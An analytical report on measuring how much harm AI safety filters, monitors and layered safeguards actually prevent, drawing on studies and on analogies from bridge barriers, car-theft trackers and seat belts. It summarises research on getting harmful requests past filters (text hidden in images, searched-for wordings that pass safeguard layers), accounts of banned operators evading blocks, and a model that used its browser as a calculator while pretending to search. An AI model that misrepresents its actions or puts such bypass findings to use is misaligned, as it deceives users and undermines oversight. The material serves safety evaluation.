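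Researchers put 100 disguised harmful requests through a filter called WildGuard and two open-weight models, InternVL3 and Pixtral. With two kinds of disguise, the filter blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. Its share was 0% when the harmful words were in a picture. It was 99% when the researchers gave the filter the original request, which a filter in real use would never receive.

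Zhang and colleagues stress that these shares divide up refusals, not prevented harm. A block counts toward the filter's share even if the model would have refused the request. They therefore also compared harmful answers with and without each filter. These are the results for 100 undisguised requests:

| Filter | Model | Blocks | Harmful answers without filter | Harmful answers with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
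| WildGuard | InternVL3 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Pixtral | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3 | 81 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral | 81 | 45 | 9 |

WildGuard blocked every request in both tests, but it prevented nine times as many harmful answers from Pixtral as from InternVL3. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests to InternVL3 without preventing any harmful answers, probably because the few requests InternVL3 answers were among the 19 that the filter missed. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the disguised requests, which prevented 9 to 20 harmful answers, and 14 to 28 when the researchers repeated the test.

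A safeguard's contribution can even be negative. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents working as control-room operators, reports that one set of guardrails cut attackers' success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same configuration, the rate rose by 9.8 points. A company therefore can't assume that a figure measured with one model applies to another.

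A filter can add more protection when the model seldom refuses. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* recorded a small model's own reply to every test prompt and identified which replies the filter would have stopped. The filter blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts. The model had answered 510 of these and refused the other 188, so 73% of the blocks changed the outcome.

Even 510 is probably too high an estimate of the harmful answers prevented, because the researchers used a keyword search to identify refusals and counted nearly all the remaining replies as answers. When one of them read 40 of these answers, six turned out to be safe. At that rate, the filter prevented about 430 harmful answers.

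Adding a safeguard can also block safe requests that the existing ones would have allowed. The same researchers tried a more lenient filter with a second check on the answers to doubtful prompts. The second check reduced answers to harmful prompts from 47 to 40, but it increased refusals of safe prompts from four to ten.

### Filters that agree with the model

A filter adds little if it recognises the same requests as the model. Karne measured this overlap for seven filters, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table covers the indirect versions of the 647 harmful requests, of which the model refused 307 and answered 340:

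| Filter | Caught among refused requests | Caught among answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The two probes and Latent Guard read the model's internal activity, while the others read only the text. The attention probe flags 45% of all requests and Qwen3Guard flags 40%, so an ordinary test would rank the probe higher. But Qwen3Guard catches slightly more of the requests the model answers, so it adds more protection.

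A company should therefore score a safeguard on what would otherwise get through. For a filter, that score is:

marginal contribution = (1 − r) × h

Here r is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and h is the share of the remaining ones that the filter catches. In Karne's test, the model answered 53% of the requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of all the requests but 4% of those the model answered, so it added protection on about 2% of the total. The best filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 59% of all the requests and added protection on about 29%.

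Retraining can help a filter catch harmful requests that the model answers. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in a range of wordings, it caught 89% of new requests of this kind, up from 24%. It also wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%.

A filter can also appear to outperform the model's own refusals while mostly duplicating them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested filters that read a model's internal activity just before it replies. At the same false-alarm rate, these filters caught 44% of harmful prompts across 15 models, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. But the gain closely followed each model's refusals, and part of it came from replies that refused or hedged in words the researchers' keyword search missed.

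### Do layers fail together?

Companies often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful prompts, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how much the layers' failures coincide. If two layers each let through 20%, then 4% gets past both when their failures are independent, and 12% does when ρ is 0.5.

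Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven layers on 100 harmful requests, using a computer search to find wordings that got through. They distinguish three meanings of failing together, because a result for one does not predict the others:

- An attacker can get the same harmful request past each layer separately, using a different wording for each.
- The same wording gets past both layers.
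- An attack gets past the whole stack.

When wordings are tailored to each layer, the layers' results will still agree to some extent because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The researchers measured this effect by running the search repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in another, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers clearly exceeded that figure. The layers did not fail independently, but the experiment gave no sign that any particular pair shared an additional weakness.

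When all seven layers were given the same 800 wordings, four blocked almost nothing, which is why those four failed together. On a second model that refused more, one of the four blocked 514 of the 800 but barely changed the outcome, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway.

The results for the whole stack, on the main model, show how misleading separate tests can be:

| Safeguards | Harmful requests that got through |
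|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker layers, alone | 65% |
| Six weaker layers, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| Six weaker layers, measured together | 57% |
| Strongest layer, alone | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |

Based on the separate tests, stacking the six weaker layers should have stopped about 17 more requests in every 100 than the best of them alone, but it stopped about seven more. Adding all six to the strongest layer, a separate classifier, made no detectable difference to security, but the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from 26% to 83%.

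The weaker layers might still be useful against another kind of attacker. A second search method got 19% of requests past the strongest layer, using about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first. Both models in the study are small and old, so its percentages may not apply to the layered safeguards that large AI companies run now.

Karne found a similar pattern even without an attacker searching for weaknesses. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of filters, the two filters missed the same requests more often than they would have if they failed independently. Karne also looked at 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single filter missed 153 of them and the best pair missed 108, but the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% for the single filter. Allowing the single filter to flag 1.8% as well cut its misses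 to 116, so most of the improvement came from accepting more false alarms.

### What "switched off" means

When a company switches off one layer to measure its contribution, it must decide what happens to the requests that layer would have judged. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows how much this matters in a gateway that screens AI agents' use of outside tools. The gateway's simple checks settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 went to the classifier.

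| What happens to borderline prompts with the classifier off | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| They go through unless a later check blocks them | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks nearly all of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious | 12 |

The researchers then left the classifier on but replaced all its verdicts with "malicious" in one run and "harmless" in another. The two runs differed on 152 decisions, so no classifier in that position could affect more than 152. All 152 prompts were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than a rule that always answers "malicious". Most of the 674 changes come from the gateway's rules for unresolved prompts, not from the classifier's judgement.

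### Why the estimate expires

A filter's marginal contribution can change whenever the model changes. If the next release in the opening example refuses 80 of the 100 requests instead of 70, the filter would still log 60 blocks, but its contribution could fall from five to zero or stay at five, depending on which ten extra requests the model refuses.

Such changes can be large. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but refusals of harmless research prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6% with version 4.7. The model refused every prompt with possible harmful uses both before and after that change, so a filter could not have stopped any more of them. With version 4.7, a filter would probably add fewer wrongful refusals, because the model itself would already refuse many of the harmless prompts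 that the filter might block.

Newer models can also refuse less often than older ones, which leaves more for a filter to catch. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports this for GPT and Claude models. Refusals can change without a new release too. *BioTIER* (2026) records differences when researchers asked the same models the same biology questions in May and again in July.

An estimate made for an older model is a reasonable starting point for a new model in the same family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behaviour varies less between generations of one family than between families, though it cautions that future training could change this.

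### Measuring one filter's share

A company could measure how much a particular filter adds by replaying a random sample of the requests the filter recently blocked on the current model, with only that filter turned off. Reviewers should judge whether each reply is harmful, rather than search for words that signal a refusal. The company should repeat the test whenever the model or another safeguard changes.

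For example, if a filter blocks 10,000 requests a month and 15% of the replies to a sample of 400 of them are harmful, the filter prevents about 1,500 harmful answers a month. The 95% margin of error is at most about 350 either way if the sample is random and the reviewers are right. Unlike a holdout, this test doesn't give anyone a dangerous answer, so a company could use it even for a weapons filter.

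The same approach works for a monitor that watches AI agents, but the test environment must also include anything else that could limit the damage. If a permission setting would have stopped the agent from deleting a database, or a backup would have restored the data within a minute, the monitor prevented little additional harm, even if it fired at the right moment.

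## What people do after they are stopped, and before they try

When a filter blocks a request that every other safeguard would have let through, the person who sent it can still open a new account, switch to another company's model or manage without AI. A filter can also prevent harm that never appears in its log, because some people who know about the filter don't try. The people a safeguard protects may take more risks once they have it.

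A replay leaves out all three responses, because it ends when the model or the agent stops. A holdout includes substitution if the company can see harm wherever it happens, but it misses deterrence, since people in both groups believe the safeguard is on. Anyone who models the path to harm has to put in a number for each response.

### What happens when a city puts a barrier on a bridge

Some of the best evidence on substitution comes from barriers and nets that prevent suicide at bridges and tall buildings. *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* covers 15 sites in Switzerland. Before the barriers and nets went up, 327 people died at these sites over a combined 2,679 months. Afterwards, 38 people died over a combined 1,101 months. At the earlier rate, about 134 people would have died in that time, so the death rate at these sites fell by 72%.

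People stopped by a barrier could have gone somewhere else to attempt suicide. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pools earlier studies to check whether they did. Suicides fell by 84% at bridges with a new barrier, and the rate at nearby sites was 1.01 times what it had been (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.20).

How much switching this rules out depends on how many people were already dying nearby. Suppose ten people a year die at a bridge, and a barrier prevents 8.4 of those deaths. If another ten die each year at nearby sites, a 20% rise there means two more deaths, equal to 24% of those prevented. If 30 die at nearby sites, a 20% rise means six more deaths, equal to 71%. The central estimate implies almost no switching in either case.

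Counting deaths over a wider area gives a better test. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* covers Victoria, Australia, from 2000 to 2019, before and after a barrier was built on the West Gate Bridge. Suicides at the bridge fell to almost zero. Jumping suicides across the state were 65% below the expected rate, with a 95% interval from 46% to 78%. If people had just jumped elsewhere, the overall rate would not have fallen. The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the expected rate was projected from an earlier trend. Jumping's share of all suicides in the state fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%.

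*Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that suicides at one Auckland bridge rose fivefold after the city removed a barrier, an increase that a general decline in suicide can't explain.

These studies can't rule out a switch to other methods. Jumping accounts for so few suicides in Victoria that even if nobody switched, the total would fall too little to stand out from normal year-to-year variation. Still, the lack of a clear rise at nearby sites suggests that many people don't look for the closest alternative, likely because many suicidal crises pass.

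The same may be true when a chatbot refuses someone who asks, in a moment of anger, how to break into an ex-partner's email. It is much less likely to be true of people who do harm for a living.

### Banned users who come back

AI companies' misuse reports mostly describe fraud gangs, state hackers and propaganda contractors, and many of these groups continue after they are stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation the company had exposed a year earlier, was again writing for the same fake news sites. The operators made fewer images with OpenAI's models than before and used other companies' tools to make videos. Part of another network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

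OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains an unusually clear case of substitution. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

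The refusal seems to have prevented very little harm, but there was also little to prevent. OpenAI found campaign videos with fewer than ten views, and the most popular meme it found on one art-sharing site had 108. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the platforms may have prevented more harm than the refusal did.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. It also describes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities into another model, and attributes the campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Resellers make it easier to switch accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that one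 network selling access to AI models ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

Two of Anthropic's biology cases show different kinds of substitution. In one, the company banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. In the other, a researcher kept using Claude for weeks, but the filters on newer models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that those models gave limited, mostly clerical help. It doesn't claim that the researchers in either case intended harm.

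The second researcher carried on with less help, so counting that person as either stopped or not stopped would be misleading. Estimating how much of the help remained after the switch would be more accurate.

We can't estimate from these reports how often people return. Anthropic says it chose notable cases that aren't typical of misuse. People who gave up after one ban are unlikely to appear in such a report, and so are people who came back without the company noticing. The cases are good evidence that determined groups find other routes, but we can't infer much from them about the other people a safeguard blocks.

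### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can ban them or enforce a filter. Some of these models refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses.

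The harm a filter on a closed model can prevent therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026, in a finding listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models for these skills, gives a gap of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

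The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using open models or resold access to closed ones. It had earlier forecast that most threat groups, apart from the most capable states, would rely on commercial and open-source models.

For someone willing to switch, the most that filters on all the closed models can prevent is the difference in uplift:

preventable uplift = u(t) − u(t − L)

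Here u(t) is the uplift from the best closed model at time t, and L is the number of months by which open models lag. In an invented example, the best closed model adds four percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and that uplift has been growing by 0.25 points a month. If open models lag by six months, they add 2.5 points. Perfect filters on the closed models would prevent the other 1.5 points, or 38% of the four points an analyst would calculate by ignoring open models. If the lag is four months, the filters would prevent only one point, or 25%.

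This may underestimate what filters prevent, because a good test score doesn't mean an attacker can easily run the model or get the same help from it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propaganda operators, probably in China, who got around a regional block to use ChatGPT even though Chinese open models were available. OpenAI doesn't know why, but some people evidently find the alternatives less attractive. A delay of a few months can also prevent harm outright if defenders use the time, for example, to fix software flaws before open models become good enough to exploit them.

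### Thefts that nobody attempted

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch the transmitter on and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so any fall in thefts protects cars with and without it equally.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was available. Other kinds of crime did not change appreciably, so thieves don't seem to have turned to burglary instead. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three LoJack transmitters in a central city prevented about one theft a year, and less than 10% of the total benefit went to the people who had bought them or to their insurers.

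By the summary's figures, a count of firings would miss most of LoJack's benefit. The average theft cost about $4,000 without LoJack and $1,000 with it. Suppose a city has 3,000 transmitters, and thieves take 2% of all cars each year. They will take 60 cars with transmitters, and LoJack will save $3,000 on each, or $180,000 in total. It will also prevent about 1,000 thefts, worth $4 million. The company's log would contain only the 60 recoveries.

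So few transmitters can have such a large effect probably because professionals steal many cars. If 2% of cars have LoJack, a thief who takes one car has a 2% chance of picking one with a transmitter, but a workshop that takes apart 100 stolen cars has an 87% chance of receiving at least one. The police can then follow the signal to the workshop. In Los Angeles, LoJack led to the breakup of 53 such workshops.

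**When thieves know which cars are protected, they can steal others instead.** Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied LoJack in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones. The risk of theft for those cars fell by about 55%, but thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts by stealing cars without LoJack in neighbouring states, especially the same Ford models. Looking only at the protected cars would therefore greatly overstate how much theft LoJack prevented.

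An AI company could get some of the deterrence that LoJack produced in the United States from a monitor that may lead to a police report, if fraudsters know that it checks some conversations but not which ones. The benefit could extend to conversations it never checks, much as Facebook's deletions reduced rule-breaking by other people in short threads. Companies can extend it further by sharing information about the people they ban, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. But users know that no company is watching an open model on a private computer. A well-publicised monitor may therefore push people who can run one to switch to it, much as LoJack moved some car thefts elsewhere in Mexico.

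A holdout wouldn't reveal this kind of deterrence. Within a city, cars with and without a hidden transmitter face the same risk of theft, so comparing them would suggest that LoJack deters nobody. Researchers have to compare whole cities, or the same city before and after LoJack arrives.

### Do safer cars make drivers less careful?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage reckless driving by making crashes less dangerous for the driver. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the new safety rules and could find no benefit from them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises his argument that the rules saved people inside cars, but more people outside them died.

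If seat belts prevent 45% of deaths, belted drivers would have to drive badly enough to have 82% more potentially fatal crashes before they lost the whole benefit. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so even slightly worse driving would put pedestrians at more risk.

Later studies mostly found a much smaller response than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, fitted Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or no sign of the effect. Schneier, in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, quotes a study by Cohen and Einav that used records of belt use from every American state and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive worse.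 The study also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated, so the agency's figure may be too high even if Peltzman's explanation is wrong.

The best support for Peltzman comes from racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. But racing drivers gain much more from turning extra safety into speed than someone driving to work does.

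Peltzman now calls his seat belt research "primitive" and says he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. He still thinks regulation always provokes some offsetting response, and says his critics mainly dispute how large that response is.

Customers who use AI agents may be more like racing drivers than commuters, because supervising an agent takes time they would like to spend on something else. Suppose a monitor stops 75% of destructive actions, and customers respond by giving their agents twice as many unsupervised tasks. Damage per customer then falls by only half, even though damage per task falls by 75%. Customers would have to quadruple their unsupervised tasks to cancel the reduction entirely. Customers also get more work done, which a company should count separately as a gain.

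### Correcting the estimate

An estimate that includes these responses has three corrections:

prevented harm = harm blocked × (1 − share who succeed elsewhere) + harm deterred − harm from added risk-taking

The harm blocked should already exclude anything another safeguard would have stopped. The share who succeed elsewhere should be measured as a share of the harm, which can differ greatly from the share of people. For example, if 90 of 100 blocked users give up, but the 10 who succeed elsewhere would have caused 80% of the harm, the right figure is 80%. If the analyst calculated the harm blocked from uplift, that figure already accounts for what people could do without AI, so the share who succeed elsewhere should count only harm done with other models. The harm deterred should exclude attempts that moved elsewhere, as most of the prevented thefts in Mexico did.

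Here is an invented example for a filter that blocks $10 million of fraud a year. The added risk-taking might come from people who become less suspicious of messages because they trust AI companies to stop scams. In the last column, one term changes at a time while the others stay at their central values.

| Term | Low | Central | High | Prevented harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who succeed elsewhere | 10% | 50% | 90% | $9.5 million to $1.5 million |
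| Harm deterred | $0 | $1 million | $10 million | $4.5 million to $14.5 million |
| Harm from added risk-taking | $0 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $6 million to $4 million |

The central values give an estimate of $5.5 million in harm prevented. The estimate ranges from $1 million more harm caused than prevented, if every term takes its least favourable value, to $19 million prevented, if every term takes its most favourable. Even the high value for deterrence is small compared with LoJack, where deterrence was worth more than nine times the direct benefit, although car thieves had no equivalent of an open model.

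A company could estimate substitution with an experiment on harmless tasks. It might ask volunteers to solve computer puzzles, give half of them a model that helps and half a model that refuses, and let everyone use any other tool. If 60% of the volunteers with the helpful model finish, and 45% of those with the refusing model do, then three-quarters of the successes happen anyway. Volunteers are probably less persistent than criminals, so the company should also look at real cases. An independent organisation could match banned users across companies and report how many reappear within three months. That would miss people who switch to open models at home, but police sometimes learn which tools an offender used by searching their computer.

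Deterrence is harder to measure. A fall in attempts after a company announces a new monitor could mean that people gave up, moved to another model or learned to disguise their requests. The company would need a count of the harm from outside its product, such as all the fraud reported to banks. If it introduced the monitor in different countries at different times, researchers could compare total fraud across them, as long as the company had enough users in each country for a change to show. The price of resold accounts might also help, because if bans make access harder to get, the price should rise and some buyers will probably drop out.

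Added risk-taking is the easiest of the three to observe for AI agents. A company can record how many tasks customers leave unsupervised, how often they approve commands within a second or two, and whether they keep backups, both before and after it introduces a monitor. A staggered rollout would show how much of the change the monitor caused. If the company also measures total damage per customer, the result will already reflect any extra risk customers take, so subtracting that risk again would count it twice.

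## What can be learned from few events or none

A safeguard that works well leaves few harmful events to count, so a company may have to judge it on three incidents or none. People who favour comparisons or holdouts expect the evidence to build up over time, while those who favour risk models, or no headline number at all, think it never will for the worst harms. Both can be right, because whether evidence builds up depends mostly on how often the harm would happen without the safeguard.

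### The rule of three

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. A company that sees no events in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If agents complete 30,000 tasks under a monitor without losing any customer's data, the 95% upper limit on the rate is one loss in 10,000 tasks. A true rate of zero and a true rate of one in 15,000 are both consistent with that record.

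Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. They start from the American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, if no events happen | 275 million | 3.9 million |
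| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Showing that a fleet was only 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

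Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human rate were known. One year's count gives only an estimate of that rate, many injuries go unreported, and the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Waymo's three serious crashes

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts over 271 million miles to June 2026, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that about three crashes occurred, compared with the 58 predicted.

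Three crashes is too far below 58 for chance to explain the gap. The 95% interval for Waymo's own average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, because a Poisson average of 0.6 would produce three or more crashes 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, or between 49 and 57 crashes prevented.

This interval accounts only for chance in Waymo's count. Chance in the human figures adds little uncertainty, because they cover billions of miles, but the benchmark could be wrong in other ways, such as how it adjusts for the streets where Waymo drives. The percentage reduction is much more reliable than the number of crashes prevented. If the right benchmark were 29 crashes instead of 58, the reduction would still be 90%, but the number prevented would fall from 55 to 26.

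The benchmark could also be too low, because Waymo doesn't correct it for serious crashes that go unreported. Waymo's own count may be incomplete too, since the company marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%. The figures also combine every software release and leave out freeways, so they can't show how safe the latest version is or how Waymo performs at high speed.

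Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles required in their easiest case.

### Two quiet years

Suppose that without a filter, someone would use AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack once in 50 years on average. A company runs a filter for two years:

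| Filter | Chance of no attack | Chance of exactly one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Prevents 90% of attacks | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% |

Two years without an attack are only 1.04 times as likely with a perfect filter as with a useless one (100% versus 96.1%). Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the filter is perfect at 51%. Reaching 95% would take 147 years without an attack.

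A single attack would be much more informative. It would rule out a perfect filter, and would be about ten times as likely with a useless filter as with one that prevents 90% of attacks.

The company doesn't know the once-in-50-years figure either. By the rule of three, two years without an attack only show that the rate with the filter on is probably below 1.5 attacks a year. A few years without an attack before the filter existed would show just as little about the rate without it.

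Waymo can collect evidence faster by running more cars. An AI company can't learn about attacks faster by adding users unless some of them are would-be attackers, so it has to wait for evidence to build up over time.

### Counting what comes before harm

One way around the shortage is to count precursors of harm, like the leading measures that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose. Traffic researchers, for example, count conflicts, in which two road users come so close that one has to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. The analyst then calculates:

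expected harm = number of precursors × share that lead to harm

For an AI agent, a precursor might be a command that would delete a customer's files, whether or not something stops it.

This assumes that the safeguard doesn't change the share of events that lead to harm. Suppose agents issue 2,000 such commands a month and 1% of them destroy data, so there are 20 losses. A monitor then cuts the commands to 1,000, and an analyst concludes that it prevents ten losses a month. But if the monitor stops only obvious mistakes that users would have caught anyway, there will still be 20 losses, and the share of commands that destroy data will have risen to 2%.

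Waymo's figures show that the share of injury crashes that are serious can change in practice. In its human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, ten of the roughly 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have been serious, but three were. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, the expected number rises to 15. Applying the human share would therefore have understated Waymo's safety, but it would overstate the benefit of a safeguard that mostly prevents minor harm.

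In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against basing safety claims on a falling rate of disengagements (takeovers by safety drivers), although they think the trend is useful for planning. As Waymo's early tests showed, nearly all disengagements are harmless. A software update could remove thousands of those without removing any of the few that prevent a crash.

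### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A language model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Even if a small test produces no harmful answers, some requests come closer than others, and the riskiest ones can help predict what will happen with many more requests. The method has four steps:

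1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Here is an invented example:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
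|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that produces a harmful answer one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

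In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives an answer that an automated judge considers harmful. They alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it needs access to the model's internal workings.

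Their results show why a single test of each request can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rewording also raised another model's chance of answering one request harmfully from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

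These forecasts assume that requests after release resemble the test requests and that the test is large enough to show how the model responds to the riskiest ones. Attackers break the first assumption when they reword their requests after a refusal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours from as few as 200 prompts, but stresses that these probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use.

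Real conversations help with this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past user conversations through a new model before releasing it. The researchers also audited about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new type of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, that would put an upper limit of about 0.0004% on the rate of any new type. They claim a looser limit of 0.003%, because they assume the audit reliably notices a new type only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new types. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

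Even common behaviours can be hard to forecast. OpenAI predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product.

A company could make these forecasts with a filter on and with it off. The difference would estimate how many rare harmful answers the filter prevents, but not what people would have done with those answers.

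### Starting from earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about a safeguard before using it, for example from tests by people trying to defeat it. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with new data. The analyst first states how likely each possible failure rate seems, which is called the prior, and updates it as results arrive. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience may add assumptions that nobody can justify.

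Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The analyst states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Of all the priors that fit the statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no failures in n trials, the result is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

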